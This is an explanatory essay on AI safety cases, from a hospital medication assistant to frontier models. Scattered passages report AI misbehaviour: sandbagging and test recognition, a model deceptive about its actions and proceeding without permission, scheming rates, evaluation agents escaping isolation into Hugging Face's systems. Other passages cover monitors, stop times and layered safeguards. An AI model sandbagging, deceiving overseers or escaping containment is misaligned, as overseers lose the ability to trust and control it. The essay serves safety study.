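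AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, particularly models that sort inputs into categories, and it covers only the machine-learning component. The hospital's assistant instead writes free text, and its vendor may license the underlying model from another company, in which case neither the vendor nor the hospital can set requirements for the training data. The full process is also laborious. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for the pedestrian-detecting component of an emergency brake, describes AMLAS as producing 34 items of safety evidence. The hospital could still use AMLAS's central idea of working from each hazard to the tests.

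### The hospital's case

The hospital begins with a claim narrow enough to support:

*The current version of the assistant, with its database, filter and pharmacist review, is acceptably safe for answering adult patients' questions about medicines this hospital prescribed at discharge, at up to 2,000 conversations a day.*

The claim doesn't cover the assistant's answers to children or pregnant patients, because the system would pass their questions to a pharmacist. It also wouldn't cover a new version of the model until someone reviewed the case.

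Next, the hospital defines "acceptably safe". Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a limit can come from an existing system, from standards or from the views of experts and users. Suppose the hospital has studied its current leaflets and phone calls and estimates that about one patient a day comes away with a dangerous dose. It could require the assistant to do better than that and to reduce the remaining risk as far as reasonably practicable.

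The argument then divides the top claim by hazard:

| Hazard | Claim | Evidence the hospital would need | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | Fewer than one dangerous dose a day reaches a patient | The vendor's test and a measurement of how many errors pharmacists catch | Pharmacists may check less carefully as they get used to good answers |
| Missed interaction | The assistant warns about every interaction on the hospital's list | Pharmacists' grades for the 400 test cases | A patient may not mention a painkiller she bought in a shop |
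| No referral to a clinician | The assistant sends patients with listed warning signs to urgent care | Doctors' grades for replies to messages based on real phone calls | Patients may leave out the symptom that matters |
| Misread advice | Patients can explain correctly how they will take their medicines | A trial in which volunteers use either the assistant or the leaflet | The volunteers may read better than the patients most at risk |

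These defeaters require different responses. The shop-bought painkiller reveals a weakness in the system, because the assistant can't warn about a drug it doesn't know of. The hospital could require the assistant to ask about other medicines before answering, then test whether patients reply accurately. The doubt about missing symptoms is serious because many participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment gave incomplete descriptions. Follow-up questions might help here too, but the hospital would need evidence from people, not just from written messages.

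The doubt about the volunteers weakens the evidence from the trial. The hospital could address it by recruiting patients who have poor eyesight or speak English as a second language. It could instead narrow the top claim to fluent readers, but then it would have to keep some other service for everyone else.

Dividing the case this way also requires the side claim that these are all the serious hazards. A reviewer might point out that if the hospital closes its phone line to save money and the assistant then breaks down, patients will have nobody to ask. The hospital would then have to add a fifth branch, for a hazard that nobody would have found by adding questions to the benchmark.

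### Where the benchmark result goes

The vendor's result belongs under the wrong-dose claim, because wrong doses are the hazard its scoring rule most likely covers. The result doesn't measure whether patients understand an answer, and it supports the claims about interactions and referrals only if the vendor shows that its questions and scoring rule covered those hazards.

Bloomfield and Rushby work through a similar case, in which an engineer wants to claim that a system is reliable because it passed N random tests. They separate the fact that it passed from the conclusion that it is reliable, then consider whether an unreliable system could also have passed. It could, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if the tester ignores the failures along the way. The engineer therefore has to show that the system passed N tests in a row and that there were no other failures. The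 hospital should demand the same evidence from its vendor, since a clean run of 1,000 is much weaker evidence if the vendor discarded an earlier run with three dangerous answers.

With that correction, the result supports an upper limit of 0.3%, or 6 dangerous answers a day, if these assumptions hold:

| Assumption | What would support it | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor tested the complete assistant in its current version | Configuration records | Vendor |
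| The vendor counted every run | The full test log | Vendor |
| The graders recognised every dangerous dose | A second grading of the same answers | Hospital pharmacists |
| The questions match those of discharged patients, and each stands for a whole conversation | A comparison with real conversations | Hospital |
| The 1,000 questions are independent | An account of how the vendor wrote them | Vendor |
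| The assistant treats patients as it treated the test | The same questions in the form of ordinary messages | Hospital and vendor |

The assumption about the complete assistant deserves particular attention. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions for which clinicians had labelled the unsafe answers and high-risk errors. On every safety measure, deployment conditions, such as the evidence a model received and whether it searched for more, explained more of the variation than model family did. Radiology questions differ from the questions patients ask, but the finding is a good reason to doubt a score from a model tested without its database.

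This assumption can also stop being true. Lee and colleagues point out that the company behind a model may make updates that the owner of a system built on it can't control. The case could therefore name the person who must recheck the first row of the table after each update.

Even if all six assumptions hold, the claim fails because the hospital's limit is one dangerous dose a day and the test can't rule out six a day.

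### Adding a pharmacist

The hospital decides that a pharmacist will read every answer before the patient does. If pharmacists catch a share s of the dangerous answers, the upper limit on the number that reach patients each day is

6 × (1 − s)

If they catch 95%, the limit falls to 0.3 a day, well below one. If they rely too much on the assistant and catch only 50%, the limit is 3 a day, and the claim fails again. These catch rates are invented, but overreliance is a real risk. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), from Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, draws on work with seven AI products. It warns that users may check an accurate system less carefully as they get used to it, so human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control.

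A business plan could easily report the 0.3 without the 95% catch rate. In the assurance case, the catch rate is a separate claim under the wrong-dose branch, with the doubt about overreliance attached to it. Until that doubt is resolved, neither the wrong-dose claim nor the top claim is supported. The formula also gives the hospital a figure to monitor, because the limit stays below one a day only while pharmacists catch more than 83% of the dangerous answers.

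To measure the catch rate, the hospital could plant dangerous answers in the pharmacists' queue, making sure that none can reach a patient. If the pharmacists catch 57 of 60, or 95%, the sample is small enough that the true rate could be as low as about 88% at 95% confidence, which makes the limit about 0.74 a day. This limit combines two uncertain estimates, each with a 5% chance of error. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the doubt in a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts in its parts, so the hospital can claim at least 90% confidence in the limit. It would have to repeat the exercise every few months because scrutiny may decline, and the planted answers must look ordinary or the pharmacists will recognise the test.

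The hospital may also want to save some of the 100 hours a day by having software select the risky answers for review. A dangerous answer would then get through if either the software or the pharmacist missed it. If pharmacists catch 95% of the dangerous answers they see, the software has to select at least 88% of all dangerous answers to keep the overall catch rate above 83%. Alternatively, the vendor could run a larger test. Under the same assumptions, with more than 3,000 clean questions instead of 1,000, the wrong-dose claim would hold even if pharmacists caught only half of the dangerous answers.

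The structure of the case creates no evidence. With the whole diagram drawn, the hospital would still have only the vendor's report, an unmeasured catch rate and three other claims with no evidence. To support the claims, it has to run the tests and trials in the diagram. It could start with the 60 planted answers, because they would take about three hours of pharmacists' time.

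## Evaluation results as evidence in safety cases for AI

The hospital's case covers one product for one group of patients. A safety case for a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has to cover more, because people may use it for almost anything, including crime. Since 2024 several research groups have sketched safety cases for such models. The simplest sketches argue that a model isn't capable of causing serious harm, and their main evidence is that it fails tests of that capability.

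The hospital wants its assistant to do well, so easy questions would make it look safer than it is. But a developer who argues that a model can't help hackers wants the model to do badly, so careless testers would make it look safer by choosing very hard tasks, writing poor instructions or giving up early.

### Arguing that a model can't help attackers

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an example for cyberattacks. They were researchers at AISI and at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Theirs is an inability argument, which claims that the model couldn't give attackers serious help even if it had no safeguards. They wrote it in the CAE notation, and each step depends on the one below it:

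| Step | What the developer claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | |
| Risk model | The model can't help a certain attacker do a certain kind of harm to a certain target | It can't raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in attacks on critical national infrastructure |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails these tasks can't give that help | Puzzles about finding and exploiting weaknesses in software |
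| Test set-up | The tests cover the ways in which an attacker could use the model | The model works through the puzzles as an automated agent, and a tester oversees it |
| Result | The model scored below the apprentice's level, and the testers got the best out of it | Scores, transcripts and an independent review |

The developer has to choose which risk models to test. Goemans and colleagues would start with the least sophisticated attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This assumes that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for the model. A model trained on huge amounts of code might fail at a step that novices find routine and still find a flaw that experts have missed, so the developer would need some evidence that tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for people and for the model.

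Each proxy task is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. A program can score the exercise, since the model either finds the string or doesn't. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how a non-expert and an apprentice would score with only an internet search to help. Experiments with volunteers can measure this, although volunteers may be less determined than real attackers.

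The model's own score can be misleading even if the pass mark is right. Suppose that non-experts solve 10% of the tasks, apprentices solve 40% and the model solves 35%. The model is below the apprentice's level. But if a non-expert and the model succeed independently of each other, at least one of them will solve

1 − (0.9 × 0.65) = 41.5%

of the tasks, which is above it. For this reason the template also allows for experiments in which people attempt the tasks with the model's help. Those experiments are expensive, and they miss a different danger, since a skilled attacker could build an automated agent around the model that does more than the model does in conversation. A developer may therefore need both kinds of test.

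The developer also has to show that the testers didn't underestimate the model. The testers should give it tools such as a web browser, train it further on relevant examples, and keep revising their instructions until its performance barely improves. Even then, a government with a private database of software weaknesses might train the model better than the testers could. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark low enough to allow for this.

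A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for 2024 models. They thought training a model further on solved tasks could reveal a hidden ability, unless the examples didn't suit the model. Developers now have more reason to check for sandbagging, because recent models often recognise that they are being tested.

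### What failed attempts prove

The template treats each claim as simply true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions assign probabilities. The number of attempts shows why this would help. Suppose a model gets ten attempts at a simulated attack and fails every time. If the attempts are independent, the method behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 26% on its chance of success per attempt. An attacker may be able to try many more times than the tester did:

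| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of failing all 10 test attempts | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 63% |
| 5% | 60% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 35% | Over 99.9% |

The last column is pessimistic for targets whose defenders would notice and block repeated attempts. But a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts would probably pass this test, and a persistent criminal could find it very useful. A model's failure is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the capability, unless the developer also reports how many attempts the model made and how close they came to succeeding.

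### How the inability argument expires

An inability argument holds only while models remain weak, as its proponents have acknowledged from the start. When AISI announced its research on safety cases, it said that arguments from capability tests were enough because existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe harms. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case with a margin for one year of improvements in the tools and instructions that people use with a model, and for a limited amount of further training. Once that margin is used up, the developer must write a new case.

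For cyberattacks, the argument no longer holds for at least some models. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, but one success is enough to disprove a claim that the model can't complete the attack. If the true rate was 30%, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have had a 34% chance of seeing only failures.

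A simulation can be easier to attack than a real network, where defenders may respond, so success in a simulation doesn't show that the model could carry out the same attack anywhere. To maintain the inability argument, though, the developer would have to show that the differences are large enough to stop the model in practice.

OpenAI reached a similar point by its own classification. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities: High, for models that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical, for models that could create unprecedented ones. In August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. In September, it classified GPT-6 Astra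 at that level.

The Critical level also exposes the weakest part of the template, its treatment of novel cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues can design tests for conventional attacks, which resemble known ones. For novel attacks, they rely on the developer to watch for them after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. They noted that no language model had yet led to a novel attack, which made this approach easier to accept at the time. It is much harder to accept for a model that its developer thinks could open up new ways of causing severe harm.

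### Relying on safeguards and behaviour

A developer whose model has a dangerous ability can argue that safeguards prevent anyone from using it, which Goemans and colleagues call a control argument. Or it can argue that the model consistently behaves well even though it could do harm, which they call a trustworthiness argument. Test results can support all three kinds of argument, but they can mislead in different ways:

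| Argument | What the developer has to show | How a good test result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't do it, even with no safeguards | The testers got too little out of the model |
| Control | The model can't do it while the safeguards are working | An attacker finds a way past them that the testers missed |
| Trustworthiness | The model could do it but doesn't | The model behaves differently outside the test, or fails too rarely for the test to catch |

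Evidence about safeguards is harder to get because attackers adapt to them. A developer can pay skilled people to attack a filter for a month, but once the model is public, many more people can attack it for as long as they like. Developers usually respond by layering safeguards. If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both. If half of the attacks that get past one also get past the other, 1 in 200 gets past both. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to duplicate aircraft software. A developer who relies on layers therefore needs evidence about how often they fail together.

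Evidence that a system will behave well is even harder to obtain. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, points out that a problem can be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. In 2024, researchers were still far from a complete safety case about scheming. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* describes an outline of one, developed with AISI, METR and others, and says that it lacks crucial details that a strong case would need.

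OpenAI's experience with a model it trained to work on tasks for long periods supports Clymer's concern. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some employees began using the model, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The new tests cover the failures that employees happened to notice, so they are weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

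Behaviour tests can still give a developer good grounds to reject a model. OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. A few clear failures were enough for this decision, but a similar number of good answers could not have shown that the model was safe.

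### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, think that frontier AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. They mainly object that these cases rely on tests at release. In their description, the developer finishes a model, looks for dangerous behaviour, doesn't find enough to worry about, and presents this as the reason the model is safe to deploy. This leaves out the earlier engineering decisions, which are most of the basis for an aircraft's safety case.

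For a language model, those decisions include what to put in the training data, which training methods to use, and whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. A developer that waits until just before release to consider these questions has few options left. It can add a filter or delay the release, but removing dangerous knowledge from the training data would mean training the model again from the start.

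They also criticise the habit of writing a separate case for each stage, such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. They disagree with a suggestion they find in work by AISI researchers that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think culture matters more for a powerful and opaque system, since nobody can check everything it does.

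The paper's example starts from the claim that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It examines two hazardous events, one in which the model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and one in which the model hides aims that conflict with its developer's. For each event, the case sets out what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards.

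For weapons, the reasoning might start with the training data, which gave the model its knowledge of them and are too vast for the developer to remove every relevant passage. The developer would therefore train the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because that method is imperfect, the developer would also train the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone would then have to accept the remaining risk and any side effects. Feakins and colleagues mention sycophancy as a side effect of training on human feedback.

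This structure shows more clearly who did what and why, but it still depends on the quality of the tests. Feakins and colleagues cite the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research as an example of risk reduction, because training lowered the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. But at least part of that improvement came from the models recognising the tests. A case covering a system's whole life would have to address this doubt, as a release case would.

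They also recommend ALARP for handling catastrophic risks. If a possible harm is unlimited, even a tiny probability of it gives an unlimited risk, so ordinary risk calculations don't work. ALARP has a similar problem, because no safeguard's cost can be grossly disproportionate to an unlimited risk. Applying the rule therefore requires first putting a finite value on the harm or deciding that some probabilities are too small to count.

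### A claim without an argument

Feakins and colleagues give an example of poor reasoning in the cyber template. The claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on three pieces of evidence: the monitoring, the plan for revising the case and the plan for emergencies. The template gives no argument for why these would be enough.

In form, this is not unusual. The lowest claims in York's own diagram also rest directly on evidence, and so do many claims in ordinary safety cases. It is a small step from a pharmacist's grade to the claim that an answer was correct. The step from a monitoring plan to "no risk of novel cyberattacks" is much larger. To complete it, the developer would have to show at least that

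time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time to serious harm

OpenAI has since published figures that show what such an argument could look like. According to Help Net Security, in August 2026 OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising during research. Staff were then expected to pause the activity if the alert was for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In November, The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that the company could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene.

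By those targets, a stop could take just over an hour. The argument would cover a slow theft of data but not an attack that does its damage in ten minutes. The Insider adds that when the monitoring model recognises a problem, it can order the stop itself, which would be much quicker. These times exclude the delay before anyone or anything notices the problem, which could be the longest part.

The figures apply to OpenAI's own research systems. A developer can't stop a model that it has released for anyone to download, because users have their own copies. Goemans and colleagues had already listed this doubt, along with the doubt that a company would willingly withdraw a profitable model. They left both for a fuller case to resolve, so they knew about the gap that the York researchers found. The critique is still right that a reader of the diagram would mistake an open question for a supported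 claim.

### In defence of starting with release

Buhl and colleagues use deployment as their main example but say safety cases could also inform decisions during development, such as whether to begin training. They note that in some industries developers write the case before building the system and update it throughout the system's life. Their sketch covers much less, but they don't claim that a case with its structure or content would be sufficient, even for models of the time.

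Advocates of safety cases see them as an improvement on companies' safety frameworks. A framework is a policy for all of a company's models. Under one, a company might release any model that scores below a certain level on tests of dangerous knowledge. A safety case for a particular model has to show both that the model is below that level and why models below it are safe enough to release. Without the second part, a developer could follow its policy and still release something dangerous.

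Buhl later developed the idea with colleagues at AISI. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, presents papers on how safety cases can help developers carry out the plans in their frameworks. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that this line of work has begun to discuss risk assessment and steps during development, but they find the discussion too brief.

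Release tests can't support the whole argument, as the risk limit in the 2024 sketch shows. Buhl and colleagues define an unacceptable risk as a probability of at least 1 in 10 million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. By the rule of three, demonstrating a lower rate from experience alone would take 30 million years of operation without such an event. Goemans and colleagues, who include Buhl, stated their limit in words because they thought a number would suggest a rigour nobody could yet achieve.

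Both camps also cite the record of safety cases in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record is irrelevant if developers don't use the methods behind it. Their point is fair, but the record is also weaker than they imply. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

The defence best supports starting with an incomplete template, because critics can then point to a particular claim and ask what supports it, as the York researchers did. It gives weaker support for treating such a template as sufficient, because serious harm can occur before anyone has to decide whether to release the system.

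### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California later sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged in the lawsuit that the incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

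The incident matters for safety cases because the harm came from a test. A case that covered only the model's public release would not have covered whether the evaluation was safe to run. Dangerous-capability test results are evidence in a safety case, but once models are capable enough, running the tests becomes a hazard that needs its own claims and controls.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already implied this for the most dangerous models. It requires safeguards for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. After the incident, and with Astra possibly at the Critical level, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it strengthened its controls. In practice, the company had moved towards the York position that a safety argument has to begin well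 before release.

A smaller incident followed on 20 September, when a model in training got limited access to the internet through a configuration error. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. In a safety case, the event would count against the claim that the model couldn't reach the internet. It would also give some support to the claim about monitoring, since OpenAI says its monitor detected the event, but one detection doesn't show what share of such events the monitor would catch.

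### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

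Under the proposed case, developers should correct training exercises that reward cheating, contain the model in secure environments, and monitor it for misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the training run should pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests, and should set limits at which such recognition would block further progress. A rising rate of recognition could then stop a run even if the model's test scores were good.

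The proposal also includes a formal search for defeaters. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, someone outside the team that wrote the case must look for holes in it and write a dissent report that includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond, and then senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run. If a new discovery, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

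This meets several of the York objections. The case is made before the harm it is meant to prevent, it deals with training methods as well as test results, and it can expire. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express notes, so they leave out deployment and the selection of data for earlier training, which Feakins and colleagues consider one of the main controls on dangerous knowledge. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

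thezvi doubts whether the plan would be enough but thinks that a company that fully implemented it would be "miles ahead" of current practice. Both parts of that judgement seem reasonable. A veto is useful only if someone is willing to use it against a costly project, and the proposal can't guarantee that. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence of willingness, although it concerned a release and not a training run.

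By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its normal process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and use by customers. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour. As the model gets wider access, the company relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

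The hospital's plan to start with one ward follows the same logic. Each stage provides evidence for the next while limiting the harm a mistake can do. But conditions also change between stages, so a model's good behavior without internet access doesn't establish how it will behave with access.

The post says that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which is weaker than a requirement. The term "safety case" may also cover very different documents. The Insider reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. When Anthropic published three safety case sketches in 2024, it estimated that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. A company that runs many research jobs is unlikely to write that much for each, so knowing that a job has an approved case tells us little about how thorough the case is.

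OpenAI has since proposed a common rule for the industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. They would set the levels using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without reaching the next level on this measure. The proposal also does not settle who would enforce the rule.

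### Broader designs for a case

The cyber template covers only one hazard, and OpenAI's guidelines cover only one stage of training. Two other designs are meant to structure a whole safety case.

In 2025 Habli, one of the three York critics, and colleagues proposed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. A balanced case covers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and makes conflicts between them explicit. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical parts of the argument, so that a reader can trace a decision about values to its effects on the design. A grounded case follows established safety practice, which includes attending to the setting and putting more effort into larger risks.

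This design would change the hospital's case in at least one place. A narrow safety argument might allow the hospital to limit the assistant to fluent readers, but a balanced one would have to address whether everyone else gets an equally good service. The design applies to both general-purpose models and narrow systems, and it includes a frontier model's dangerous abilities in the wider case for the system that uses the model.

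Lee and colleagues (2026) offer reusable templates for building AI safety cases, which combine types of claim, argument and evidence. A claim might state a limit on what a system does or can do, an argument might compare the system with an alternative, and the evidence might come from experiments, experts or records of actual use. The work also includes patterns for common problems in AI, such as testing a system without a reliable answer key, keeping a case valid through model updates, and deciding whether a risk is below a threshold.

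A developer can combine the two designs, using the BIG argument to decide what a complete case has to cover and the templates to write the individual branches. A hospital with little experience would probably find the templates easier to use, but it could fill them in correctly and still omit a serious hazard. A developer could also list every hazard and ethical concern but support its claims with poor evidence. With either design, the claims still depend on test results, field data and expert judgement.

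### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish

Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Anthropic described its 2024 sketches as outlines of an argument's structure and said they were not "full-fledged safety cases". A full case would add measurements, experimental designs and plans for reducing risk, and would ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

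Evaluation results make up much of what these companies tell the public about particular models. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how Google DeepMind combines automated tests with red-teaming, and how its documents for Gemini models assess harmful content and advanced capabilities separately. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves in longer conversations. Its system cards also give overall judgements, such as the "low" rating for catastrophic risk from Opus 5.5.

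A system card of this kind contains a claim and a good deal of evidence. To turn it into a safety case, the company would have to add an argument connecting the two, including an account of which results the rating depends on, what would change the rating, and how the company dealt with each serious doubt. For example, the audit of Mythos 5.2 found that in 43% of transcripts, the model's recognition that it was being tested had affected a concrete choice. In a safety case, the company would have to explain why the "low" rating is justified despite that finding, or lower its confidence in the rating.

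Under OpenAI's guidelines, outsiders get only limited access to its safety cases. In 卜's account, the internal oversight committee would see the cases, auditors would get enough access to check them, and the public would get the findings of investigations into serious incidents. OpenAI has also signed agreements with four outside assessors. A hospital whose assistant runs on one of these models would therefore have to rely on others' judgement of the developer's safety case, and would still have to write its own safety case about patients and their medicines.

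## Confidence and independence: when a written case deserves belief

Few readers of a safety case can repeat the work behind it, so they must decide how far to trust the people who wrote it. Safety engineers and AI researchers have given several reasons for distrust. The best-known example is a safety case for a military aircraft that later caught fire in flight.

### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

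Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she recommends that engineers look instead for ways the system could cause an accident. This bias can affect honest people. A pharmacist who has spent six months on the hospital's case may sincerely read an ambiguous result as a pass.

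On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air duct. In the years before the accident, BAE Systems had written a safety case for the Nimrod for a team at the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss.

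Haddon-Cave called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ supported the work without reading the reports it was supposed to check.

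The usual reply to Leveson is a recorded search for defeaters, as in Assurance 2.0. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave people with strong views on the death penalty studies of whether it deters murder. Asking them how they would have judged the same study if its results had pointed the other way reduced their bias considerably, while telling them to be fair did little. But the participants had no commercial stake in their conclusions, and a company preparing to launch a product may be harder to persuade.

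The Nimrod case shows a limit of this reply. The team had recorded many open hazards, which are much like unresolved defeaters, but no one refused to accept the case until the engineers had dealt with them. Leveson is therefore right about the danger, but her remedy can be part of a safety case if unresolved doubts block approval. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep the method in a shorter form and rename it the "risk case". Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence later considered risk cases and rejected them.

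### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Leveson also complained that most of the literature explained how to write a safety case or gave opinions about the method, without testing whether it works. In a later report for NASA, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and collected the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits. Evidence from practitioners is useful but limited, because an engineer may remember that writing a case exposed a fault without knowing whether another method would have exposed it too.

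Real cases can also contain bad reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examined three cases and found fallacies in all of them. One was for flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, one for European air traffic management, and one for a nuclear waste repository. The paper's list of fallacies includes generalising from too few examples and leaving out important evidence, and the hospital could easily do either with its 1,000 questions. Three cases can't establish how common such errors are, and a badly argued conclusion may still be true. But the result means that a reader shouldn't accept a case just because it has the right structure.

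Better evidence would be hard to get because serious accidents are rare. Suppose half the companies in a large industry wrote safety cases, and doing so halved their rate of serious accidents. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would have to wait for about 23 accidents at those companies and 46 at the others. It would be quicker to plant known hazards in a design, have one team write a safety case and another use a checklist, and count the hazards each team finds. This would measure how well the method finds hazards, but not how many lives it saves.

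Defenders of safety cases can fairly ask whether the alternatives have better evidence. Leveson's preferred example of an alternative is SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that certifies submarines against flooding using verifiable records and regular audits. From 1915 to 1963, the navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It started SUBSAFE after the last of these losses and has not lost a certified submarine since. At the old rate, it would have lost about 20 more.

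Advocates of safety cases have no record as impressive as SUBSAFE's. But the navy also changed its submarines and training over those decades, so SUBSAFE may not deserve all the credit. SUBSAFE also has a narrow purpose, which makes it easier to specify what inspectors should check. Nobody has a comparable list of checks for a language model that answers patients' questions. For now, the weak evidence for safety cases is a good reason not to treat one as proof of safety. It is a weaker reason to rely on a benchmark score alone, since a score has most of the same gaps and a reader can't see them.

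### Putting a number on confidence

A hospital director might reasonably ask how confident the case's writers are, and expect a percentage. The vendor's result, for example, supports the limit of 6 dangerous answers a day only if six assumptions hold. Suppose the hospital is 90% confident in each assumption, and leave aside the statistical uncertainty in the limit itself. The hospital's confidence that all six hold depends on how it combines the numbers:

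| Method | All six at 90% | Five at 90%, one at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Take the average | 90% | 75% |
| Take the lowest | 90% | 0% |
| Multiply, assuming independence | 53% | 0% |
| Subtract the sum of the doubts from 100% | At least 40% | 0% |

The average is wrong here. If the hospital knew that the vendor had tested a different model, one assumption would be false and the limit would have no support, yet the average would still be 75%. The other methods avoid this mistake, but their results for the same judgements range from 40% to 90%. To choose between them, the hospital would have to know how the doubts are related, which is usually harder to estimate than the doubts.

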